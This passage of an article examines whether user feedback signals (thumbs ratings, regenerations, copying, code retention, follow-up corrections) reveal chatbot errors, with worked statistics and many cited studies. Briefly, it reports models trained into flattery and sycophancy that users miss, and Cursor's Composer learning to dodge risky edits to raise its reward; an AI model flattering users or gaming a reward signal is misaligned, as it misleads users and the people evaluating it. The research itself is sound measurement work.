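Matching the units would not be enough either. Suppose the physicians had judged 100 single comments, calling 84 accurate, and the expert had found 79 fully correct. Those totals are compatible with all three of these invented results:

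| | Physicians reject only wrong comments | Physicians reject comments almost at random | Physicians reject only correct comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Wrong, called accurate | 5 | 18 | 21 |
| Correct, called accurate | 79 | 66 | 63 |
| Phi | 0.85 | −0.02 | −0.23 |

An analyst could make a better comparison from the study's records by pairing the physician's rating of each chat with the share of comments that the expert found correct. This would produce 55 pairs, but the estimate would be imprecise because only nine of the ratings fell short of agreement. The expert grades are uncertain too. Only one expert graded the comments, and when two experts had independently labelled the techniques in practice chats, their kappa was 0.43 at first and 0.69 after they discussed and refined the definitions.

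Hao and colleagues report a similar pair of averages for their prostate cancer chatbot. Fifteen patients gave it a usability score of 83.7 out of 100, and three clinicians gave its answers an average of 2.9 out of 3 for correctness. The patients' questionnaire included questions such as whether the chatbot was frustrating to use. Three patients declined to share their chats, so the clinicians did not see all the conversations behind the usability score.

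The German rheumatology study came closest to the missing comparison, because its users and rheumatologists both judged single answers. But Wilhelmi and colleagues gave the rheumatologists a random sample of 100 answers, which would contain only about 43 that users had rated, including about three dislikes. With so few dislikes, even a full cross-tabulation would provide almost no evidence about whether dislikes identify errors. The comparison would have been possible if the rheumatologists had graded all 190 disliked answers and a few hundred liked ones.

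## Finding out what ratings respond to besides accuracy

A low phi coefficient can have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Users may miss the errors, notice them but not mind, or care about accuracy but care more about something else, such as length. If users can't see errors, links to sources might help. If they see errors and forgive them, the company may only need a separate button for rating accuracy.

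### Modelling the rating

The cheapest diagnosis reuses the answers that experts have already graded. An analyst records a few other features of each rated answer and fits a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature is related to the rating when the others stay the same:

log odds of thumbs up = β₀ + β₁(accurate) + β₂(length) + β₃(confident tone) + β₄(agrees with user) + β₅(refusal) + subject + user

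The odds are the chance of a thumbs up divided by the chance of a thumbs down, and e raised to the power β₁ is the odds ratio for accuracy. If users give a thumbs up to 90% of accurate answers and 80% of otherwise similar wrong ones, the odds are 9 and 4, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means accuracy makes no difference. Refusals are coded 0 for "accurate" and 1 for "refusal", so β₅ compares a refusal with a wrong answer. The last two terms account for subjects that attract better ratings and for users who are unusually generous or harsh.

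It helps to fit the model with and without the other features. If the odds ratio for accuracy drops to about 1 once the subject is included, the original association came from differences between subjects, as in the earlier example of writing and design tasks. If it rises once length is included, accurate answers were probably longer and users disliked the length. The analyst can also multiply "accurate" by "confident tone" and add the product as another term. A negative coefficient on this term would mean that accuracy affects ratings less when the tone is confident, as one would expect if confidence hides errors.

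A sample with 20 wrong answers is too small to fit a model with this many terms. The model also describes only rated answers, so finding out what makes people rate an answer at all requires a separate model.

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to 1,146 ratings from 191 caregivers in the United States. The caregivers read GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall satisfaction and for eight separate qualities. Before seeing any answers, more than 80% had rated the importance of accuracy and credibility as high or very high, but usefulness and thoroughness had the strongest links with satisfaction.

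| Quality, as the caregiver saw it | Odds ratio per extra point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

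The intervals for usefulness and accuracy overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. More importantly, "accuracy" here means how correct the answer seemed to the caregiver. Errors the caregiver missed would not have lowered the score, so the link between satisfaction and expert-graded accuracy is probably weaker than 1.81. Each caregiver also gave all nine scores, and someone who liked an answer may have scored it higher on everything.

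Some caregivers rated much more generously than others. By the model's estimates, a caregiver one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving a higher satisfaction score, which was a larger effect than that of an extra point for accuracy. A company can't separate differences in generosity from the effect of the answers if its feedback logs have no user identifiers.

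Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, avoided having one person give every score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten types of error, while a different group scored the texts' overall quality using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the quality scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

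Some of that difference may come from noise in the error checks. Crowdworkers agreed closely on what counted as a refusal (AC1 of 0.94) but less on factual errors (0.64), and noisy labels tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. This is a good reason to use expert grades in the model, despite their cost.

### Measuring length, agreement and tone

Modeling the effect of answer length on ratings takes more than one linear term. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. In the caregiver survey, 120 of 415 negative comments complained that an answer was too long or slow to reach the point, and 116 complained of too little detail. With a single linear term, these opposing reactions could nearly cancel out and make length appear not to matter. Sorting answers into length bands avoids this.

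Agreement with the user is harder to measure, and it matters because developers can end up training models to flatter, as happened with the GPT-4o update of 2025. It can be scored only when the user has stated a view. If a user suggests that women in New Zealand won the vote in 1919, an answer that agrees is wrong, because the correct date is 1893. The sample therefore also needs users who guessed 1893, so that the statistical model can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of error.

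Users react differently to agreement. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complain that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback worthless, while others describe the validation as helpful. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one on problem-solving tasks, and participants' ratings of helpfulness and reliability suggested that most hadn't noticed the effect of the sycophancy. But a few treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that the chatbot might be making things up.

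An LLM judge may also confuse agreement with courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes engaging with a user's view from deferring to it, but the judges' scores for receptiveness and social sycophancy correlated at 0.67 on one set of open-ended questions. Asking the judge a narrower question, such as "Does the answer endorse the user's claim?", should work better than asking how agreeable the answer is.

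Answer length can also be correlated with agreement. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.18 between length and sycophancy score across 1,200 answers, but 0.55 among answers to prompts that used pressure from an authority. Flattery may take more words, or the judges may have scored answers as more sycophantic because they were long. Putting both features in the same regression helps separate their effects, but can't do so fully when they nearly always occur together.

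### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing ratings of different answers to the same question removes differences in subject and difficulty. Suppose 200 users who ask when women won the vote in New Zealand are told 1893, which is correct, and another 100 are told 1919. If 85% of the first group and 80% of the second click thumbs up, the gap of 5 percentage points can't come from the topic. It could still come from the users, because someone who suggests 1919 in the question may be more likely to get 1919 back. The comparison also requires a question popular enough to collect many ratings.

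Deliberate rewriting gives the analyst more control. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* compares people's reactions to original answers and to more receptive rewrites, and allows for small differences in length with a simple regression:

difference in rating = α + β × (difference in number of words)

Here α is the estimated preference for the rewrite when both versions are equally long. People still preferred the receptive versions. A company could use the same calculation for pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. α would then measure how much accuracy alone changes the rating. Each participant should see only one answer from a pair, so that the other answer doesn't reveal the error.

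Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also change its facts. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual errors. Experts therefore have to grade the rewritten answers again. Hosking and colleagues graded a subset of the answers themselves and could then compare the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers found.

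| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Even if every error the crowdworkers flagged was real, they caught roughly a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and under a tenth in authoritative ones. The researchers had asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which few chatbot users do before rating an answer. Raters also tended to give assertive answers higher quality scores (correlation of 0.68).

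The researchers weren't neutral graders, since they were testing their own hypothesis, and the models are long obsolete. But a more recent experiment at Penn State had a similar result. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a chatbot a health question, and it gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People trusted the more conversational version more. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

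A small warning icon made little difference to how credible participants found the answer. Some could also click a button to check the information, and those who did found it less credible afterwards. This suggests that at least part of the problem is that people don't notice errors. The experiment measured credibility instead of thumbs ratings. Because every answer was false, it also can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true from false or makes them believe everything a bit more.

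### Planting known errors

An experiment with planted errors can separate the users who miss an error from those who notice it and don't mind. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Is That Clear?*, although they aimed to study chatbots that ask clarifying questions. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements. Each person received one sound answer and two that broke a requirement. One flawed answer recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one.

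The researchers did not mention errors in the instructions. Participants chose which paragraphs of each answer they wanted changed, or accepted the answer as it was. The researchers waited until the end to explain each planted problem and ask whether the participant had noticed it, suspected something or seen nothing wrong.

| What the participant reported | Flawed paragraphs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
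| Noticed the problem | 162 | 24% |
| Suspected something | 84 | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 92% |

These percentages imply that participants accepted about 220 flawed paragraphs. They had noticed nothing wrong in nearly half of these, had only suspected something in about a third, and had noticed the problem in fewer than a fifth. So they accepted most of them without having identified the problem, and they rarely asked for a change when they had only a vague suspicion.

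People may overreport noticing problems, because it is easy to believe you saw a problem after someone has explained it. Participants had described the problem in writing in only 72% of the cases where they later said they had noticed it. A company could ask people what was wrong with an answer before telling them about the problem. It could also describe errors that were never in the answers and count how many people claim to have noticed them.

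For thumbs ratings, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Write a correct and an incorrect version of each answer, with the same length and tone, and have experts check both.
2. Recruit people who consent to take part in research, and show each of them one version of each answer, at random.
3. Let them click thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing, as they could in the real product.
4. After the last answer, ask what they thought was wrong with each one.
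5. Reveal and correct every planted error, and ask whether it would have mattered to them.

The company should ask people about errors only after their last rating, because asking earlier would make them more suspicious of the next answer. It shouldn't plant errors in its live product, where users might act on them.

The share of wrong answers that get a thumbs down then splits into two parts:

P(down) = P(noticed) × P(down if noticed) + P(missed) × P(down if missed)

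In these two invented results, users give a thumbs down to the same share of wrong answers for very different reasons.

| | Errors are hard to spot | Errors are easy to forgive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers shown | 200 | 200 |
| Error noticed | 30 | 160 |
| Thumbs down when noticed | 27 (90%) | 40 (25%) |
| Error missed | 170 | 40 |
| Thumbs down when missed | 17 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| All thumbs down | 44 (22%) | 44 (22%) |

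If the correct versions also get a thumbs down 10% of the time, people who missed the error rated the wrong answer as they would have rated the right one. A new label on the button would achieve little where errors are hard to spot, because most users won't have noticed anything to report. But if errors are easy to forgive, users already notice most of them, and the company could ask users about them.

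Factual errors are likely to be hard to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, so they dropped factual errors from the main experiment. If only about 5% of people notice an error, a company would need around 2,000 ratings of wrong answers to study 100 people who noticed one. Paid participants may read more carefully than ordinary users, though ordinary users have more at stake in the answer.

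People who first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7). They also accepted more of the flawed answers unchanged (52% against 39%), and more of the sound answers. A feature like this could plausibly raise a chatbot's positivity rate while also leading its users to accept more errors.

### False beliefs and regrets in real conversations

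Experiments can't show how people rate errors that affect their own lives. The January 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, led by an Anthropic researcher, offers some evidence from more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. A language model labelled conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and others in which they seemed to have acted against their own values and regretted it. The share of positive ratings was above the overall baseline for the first group and well below it for the second.

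The natural explanation is that users give a bad answer a low rating once they know it was bad. People who regret sending a message Claude drafted know that something went wrong, unlike people who have come to believe in a conspiracy.

However, the way the conversations were labeled weakens this contrast. The signs of an adopted false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and the signs of a regretted action included remarks such as "you made me do stupid things". These remarks already show that the user is pleased or angry, so the ratings would probably differ even if accuracy played no part. In the same study, ratings were also more positive than the baseline for conversations that only had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, a label that doesn't require any such remark. That result is better evidence that users like some misleading conversations, though it is weaker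 evidence about whether they ended up believing anything false.

More than 95% of the labelling model's labels fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a one-level error can turn "mild" into "moderate", and only moderate and severe cases counted. The analysis treats each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a user who liked one helpful reply could appear to approve of the rest. The raters had also chosen to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more accurate reply. But the pattern held across subjects, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain it.

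These cases are also too rare to change a company's overall positivity rate much. In a separate random sample of Claude conversations, about 0.05% had signs of an adopted false belief and 0.02% had signs of a regretted action. And validating someone's belief that they are under surveillance is a very different mistake from getting a date wrong.

### When users have good reasons for a low rating

Effort can lower ratings even when the result is better. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 297 people wrote workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For some of them, the assistant first asked about the goal and the reader and helped divide up the task. Their briefs were 0.29 standard deviations better (Hedges' g), but they rated the assistant 0.34 points less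 helpful on a five-point questionnaire.

This test measured essay quality, not factual accuracy, and participants answered a questionnaire about the assistant as a whole instead of giving each answer a thumbs rating. An LLM judge scored the essays and agreed only moderately with human raters, but the human raters favoured the guided group by more than the judge did, so the improvement was probably real.

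The participants may still have been right about the assistant. Those with the guided version spent about 28 minutes on the task, against 16 for the others, and found it more demanding. Someone who wants an adequate brief quickly can reasonably call the slower tool less helpful. Someone using a chatbot for medical advice might accept the extra time and effort for a better answer.

Satisfaction is worth measuring, and many dislikes of accurate answers are justified. One caregiver in Huang and colleagues' survey felt overwhelmed by a long answer while looking after a sick child. Others objected that an answer gave no sources or didn't say when to seek medical help, and one pointed out that vague guidance could delay a trip to the emergency room. Such an answer would deserve a thumbs down even if every sentence in it were true. Preferring a receptive answer to a brusque one is also reasonable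 if both are equally accurate.

A company that finds such dislikes should fix the long answers and the missing advice rather than discard the dislikes as noise or train its users to click differently. But it can't count those dislikes as errors, or conclude that accuracy has improved if they disappear after a rewrite.

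## Testing regenerations and copying as signs of accuracy

Users leave most answers unrated, but a chatbot's log also records when they regenerate, copy or correct an answer. These signals could reveal errors that ratings miss. A company can test them as it would thumbs ratings, by comparing how often experts find errors in answers with and without each signal.

### One test for any signal

The test uses the same kind of weighted, expert-graded sample as before, with a small change to the strata. If users regenerate 5% of answers, a random draw of 1,000 unrated answers will contain only about 50 that someone regenerated. Analysts can fix this by splitting the unrated stratum into regenerated, copied, corrected and none of these, with a further stratum for answers that have more than one signal. The experts shouldn't see any of the signals. The analyst then takes four steps for each signal:

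1. Add up the weighted counts of wrong and right answers, with and without the signal.
2. Calculate precision and sensitivity, as for thumbs-down ratings.
3. Calculate the likelihood ratio.
4. Check whether the signal still predicts errors among answers with the same thumbs rating.

The likelihood ratio compares how often the signal appears on wrong and right answers:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong answers with the signal / share of right answers with the signal

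A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common on wrong and correct answers, so it is useless for finding errors. The next table uses an invented log of 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong.

| Signal | Answers marked | Wrong | Right | Precision | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 3% | 9 |
| Regeneration | 500 | 90 | 410 | 18% | 9% | 2 |
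| Follow-up correction | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 15% | 9 |

Thumbs-down ratings and corrections have the same precision and likelihood ratio, so an answer with either signal is equally likely to be wrong, but corrections flag five times as many errors. Regenerations flag three times as many errors as thumbs-down ratings, though reviewers would have to read between five and six regenerated answers to find each error. The absence of a regeneration is very weak evidence that an answer is accurate, since 9.6% of the answers that nobody regenerated are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

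Like sensitivity and specificity, the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how often the chatbot is wrong, as long as users react to right and wrong answers as before. Multiplying the odds of an error before the signal by the ratio gives the odds after it. In the example, the ratio is 9, so a thumbs down raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 9 to 9, or the 50% precision in the table. If a later model is wrong 1% of the time, the same ratio raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, and precision falls to about 8%.

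To illustrate the fourth step, suppose users also regenerated 20 of the 60 disliked answers, and 10 of those 20 were wrong. Half of the disliked answers are then wrong whether or not anyone regenerated them, so regeneration adds no information about accuracy beyond the thumbs down. Among the other 9,940 answers, 17% of the regenerated ones and 9% of the rest are wrong, and regeneration has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. When so few answers are rated, a signal's value depends almost entirely on what it adds for unrated answers.

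A logistic regression can test several signals together:

log odds of a wrong answer = β₀ + β₁(thumbs down) + β₂(thumbs up) + β₃(regenerated) + β₄(copied) + β₅(corrected) + subject + user

Unrated answers are the baseline. As in the earlier model of ratings, the last two terms allow for differences between subjects and between users. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), for example, programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones.

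The test doesn't need a huge sample if the signal is as informative as regeneration in the example. With 200 regenerated answers and 1,000 others, the error shares would be about 18% (give or take roughly 5 percentage points) and 10% (give or take roughly 2), which are far enough apart to distinguish.

### What makes people regenerate

A user may regenerate an answer because it is wrong, because they want more slogans to choose from, because they dislike the style, or because the page failed to load. Some users regenerate an answer they doubt to see whether the chatbot repeats it, and that answer may well be right. Analysts can exclude answers that never finished loading, since there is nothing to grade, and the screening for checkable answers already removes slogans. They should count menu choices such as "More Concise" as a separate signal.

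The same ambiguity arises when users type a new request instead of pressing the button. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) found that people who searched a creative design tool's gallery reworded 33.1% of their requests, usually because the results were irrelevant. People who used the tool's chat assistant reworded 44.4%, but mostly to adjust a design they could already see, such as by asking it to "make it bluer". The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the assistant failed more often. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then simply for 20 more. By the last request, the user might have been disappointed, or might have liked the list and wanted a longer one.

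As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare regenerations with expert grades of accuracy. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, defined a "retry rate" as the share of a chatbot's replies that users regenerated at least once. They proposed labelling every regenerated reply as unsatisfactory and every other reply as reasonable. These labels were an assumption about how engaging the replies were on Chai, an app where people chat with fictional characters for entertainment. Two years later, Nam and colleagues listed high regeneration rates among the signals for future research.

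The likelihood ratio of 2 in the example is therefore only an illustration. The real ratio could easily be closer to 1 for factual questions, because a user who is told 1919 and sees nothing wrong has no reason to ask again.

Clicks on links, a different signal, allow a rough comparison. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) studied reports written by Asta, an AI tool for scientific research. It found an average click rate of 5.5% on reports that an LLM judge rated high quality and 3.8% on those it rated low quality, a ratio of about 1.4. The judge assessed overall quality, so the ratio for accuracy could be different.

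### Copying depends on belief

People usually copy an answer because they believe it and intend to use it, so copying is a better sign of belief than of accuracy. A student who believes a chatbot's wrong claim that women in New Zealand won the vote in 1919 will copy that date into an essay as readily as another student copies the correct date, 1893. People also copy answers they don't believe, to check them in a search engine, quote them to a colleague or complain about them.

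For copying, the analyst inverts the likelihood ratio, dividing the share of right answers that users copy by the share of wrong answers that they copy. Suppose users notice one in ten wrong answers and never copy those, but copy 20% of all other answers. They then copy 20% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.1. In the log of 10,000 answers, 90.9% of copied answers would be right, against 89.8% of the others. An analyst would need more than 10,000 expert grades in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Copying can be a useful sign of accuracy only if users notice many errors before they copy.

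An experiment with 162 people suggests that expectations affect how much of a chatbot's wording people reuse. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, told some participants that their model was better than it really was and others that it was worse. One task was to invent humorous phrases from sets of initials. Participants who expected a better model submitted phrases about twice as close to its wording (0.32 against 0.17 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). The descriptions did not affect the quality of participants' work.

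The first group also had weaker models on average, because only a weaker model could be presented as better than it was. Differences between the models may therefore explain part of the gap in wording. The task also had no correct answer. In another task, writing a message to a recruiter, nearly everyone stayed close to the model's draft regardless of what they had been told.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists assessed 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build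 trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in hospitals. But if accepted suggestions had been logged as successes, the log would probably have included many of these mistakes.

Tracking users more closely may not solve the problem. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers. With these records, predictions of which of two answers a worker preferred were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% without them and about 50% for guessing. The workers were asking about topics they didn't know well, so even perfect predictions of their preferences might reveal little about the answers' accuracy.

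### Accepted and copied code

Code offers a better test of copying, because researchers can run it to see whether it works. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (*The RealHumanEval*, 2024) gave 243 people 35 minutes to solve programming tasks and checked their solutions with hidden tests. Some participants had an AI model that suggested code as they typed, some had a chat assistant with a copy button, and some had no AI. Three of the models, all now obsolete, were used for both suggestions and chat.

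| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-in suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Time per task, compared with no AI | 10 seconds longer | 64 seconds shorter | 78 seconds shorter |

Participants accepted and copied the least code from CodeLlama-34b, yet they finished tasks faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Ranking the models by acceptance or copying would therefore have put these two in the wrong order. Acceptance and copying did match participants' ratings of how helpful each model was, which suggests that they measure much the same thing as a thumbs rating. Participants may have used less of CodeLlama-34b's code partly because it was slower, taking about 10 seconds to answer in chat while the other two models took about 5.

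This is evidence against relying on copying, but it isn't decisive. The comparison covers only three models, the differences in copying were not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5's time saving was the only significant one in the table. Time per task also isn't the same as accuracy. The study compares model averages, so it doesn't show whether participants copied correct replies more often than incorrect ones.

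Acceptance also depends on whether the user wanted help. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared automatically. Mozannar and colleagues add that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it.

### Code and text that people keep

This last habit is a reason to check whether people keep the suggestions they accept. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and those two models also saved programmers more time. Retention is probably more informative than acceptance because programmers have had time to run the code.

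GitHub has made a similar change to how it evaluates Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters users accept and keep. It still tests separately whether the code works, which is sensible because people can keep code with a bug they haven't found.

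Edits are harder to interpret. For *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,600 edits that more than 1,000 programmers made to AI-written code. The programmers abandoned 31% of the AI's suggestions within 15 minutes. An LLM judge classed 56% of the edited versions as changes to what the code did, a category that includes both corrected logic and new features, and only 9% as removals. The mix of edits barely differed among the 20 models in the data (Cramér's V = 0.05). The dataset has no tests of whether the code worked, so it can't show which edits fixed errors.

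Over longer periods, people change code for many reasons unrelated to its original quality. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the AI-written code they had added to their projects, and it is unlikely that so much of it was wrong. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed nearly 650,000 lines of code in public projects and found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors than the code itself of whether someone would modify AI-written code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that whether AI-written code appears to outlast human code can depend on how survival is measured. Changes made within minutes or hours are probably a better test of accuracy than changes made over months.

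High retention can also mean that users didn't check what they kept. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users kept 59.4% of agent-written code overall, but 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the coding to the agent. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have looked less closely.

Edits are more likely to reveal errors when the person editing knows what the text should say. Clinicians checking a draft note of their own consultation know what the patient told them, whereas chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, so an unedited note may still be incomplete.

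Even here, the amount of editing is a poor measure of error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned long paragraphs into bullet points. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. Correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg changes one character, while reformatting an accurate paragraph can change hundreds.

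Unused drafts are also an ambiguous sign of accuracy. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Many of the unused drafts may have been accurate replies to messages that needed no response.

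### When a company trains on the signal

Using a behavioural signal to improve a chatbot can have side effects, and it can change what the signal means. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for side effects in an early study using 3.1 million BlenderBot messages. They trained classifiers to predict how users would react to a message, such as whether they would reply. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies to an existing conversation, and a classifier picked the one with the best predicted reaction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled undesirable behaviour.

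| Reaction the chatbot aimed for | Crowdworkers' preference over the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The preference column is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost. Aiming for any reply produced more controversial messages and no clear improvement, perhaps because provoking people easily gets them to respond. Pang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or use regeneration or copying as signals. No users responded to the new replies, so the study can't show whether the predicted reactions became more common.

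Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A company that looked only at the share of edits users kept could have mistaken the drop in edits for progress, since avoiding difficult edits can raise that share. After training on a signal, a company therefore needs a new expert-graded sample to check whether the signal still predicts errors.

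## Testing follow-up corrections as signs of error

A user who replies "No, it was 1893" gives an analyst more information than one who clicks thumbs down, because the reply identifies the error and offers a replacement. A company can test follow-up corrections in the same way as regenerations and copying, but it also has to find the corrections among other messages and allow for users who "correct" an answer that was right.

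### Sorting the messages

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sort follow-up messages into five categories in their September 2026 paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. The table below follows their sorting instructions. In the invented examples, a chatbot has just told the user that women in New Zealand won the vote in 1919.

| Category | Example | Value as a sign of error |
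|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I'm asking about voting, not standing for parliament" | Weak, because the first question may have been unclear |
| Correction with the right answer | "No, it was 1893" | Strong, if the user is right |
| Complaint without the right answer | "That's wrong" | Moderate, but an expert can't tell which claim the user means |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Weak, because people also ask this about right answers |
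| Praise | "Great, thanks" | None, because a user who believes 1919 would send it too |

Anything else, such as a new question, counts as no feedback.

These categories are designed to detect dissatisfaction in general. The instructions give the example of a user who said Tuesday and got Thursday, where the chatbot got the request wrong, not a fact. A company measuring accuracy should therefore separate messages that dispute a fact from messages that say the chatbot misunderstood.

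Researchers also define "request for clarification" differently. In the 2026 paper, it means expressing doubt or asking the chatbot to check its answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) defines it as asking for information that the answer left out. "Are you sure?" fits the first definition and "Can you add a source?" fits the second, so counts from the two papers aren't comparable.

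When a message fits two categories, Liu and colleagues keep the more informative one, ranking corrections first, then complaints, clarification requests and rephrasings. They needed a rule like this for only 5 of 443 messages.

### Checking the sorter by hand

A month's log contains too many messages for people to sort, so a language model usually does it. Liu and colleagues found that a model can do this very badly. They labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, where many users were trying out models, and WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Two researchers independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74 when they chose only between positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 with all the categories.

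They then compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. Only about 30% of the messages that it labelled negative feedback really were, and it found 58% of the negative feedback in the sample. The paper's tables disagree about how common feedback was, so these figures are approximate, and current models would probably do better. But a company can't know how much better its own sorter is without checking:

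1. Have the model sort every follow-up message, showing it the conversation up to that message and nothing later.
2. Draw messages at random from each category, including "no feedback".
3. Have two people label the drawn messages independently, without seeing the sorter's label, the thumbs rating or the expert grade.
4. Compare their labels with the sorter's, using sampling weights.

The first step is easy to get wrong because the prompts in both papers give the sorter the whole conversation. If the chatbot's next reply begins "You're right, I apologise", the sorter may label the user's message a correction for that reason alone.

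The checkers in the third step decide only what the user was trying to do, so most of them don't need to be experts in the subject. Suppose the sorter labels 400 of 10,000 follow-up messages as corrections. The checkers read 200 of those and agree with 140, or 70%. They also read 400 of the other 9,600 messages and find eight corrections that the sorter missed. Across the whole log, the sorter therefore found an estimated 280 corrections and missed an estimated 192, so it found about 59% of them. Because the checkers found only eight missed corrections, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 380.

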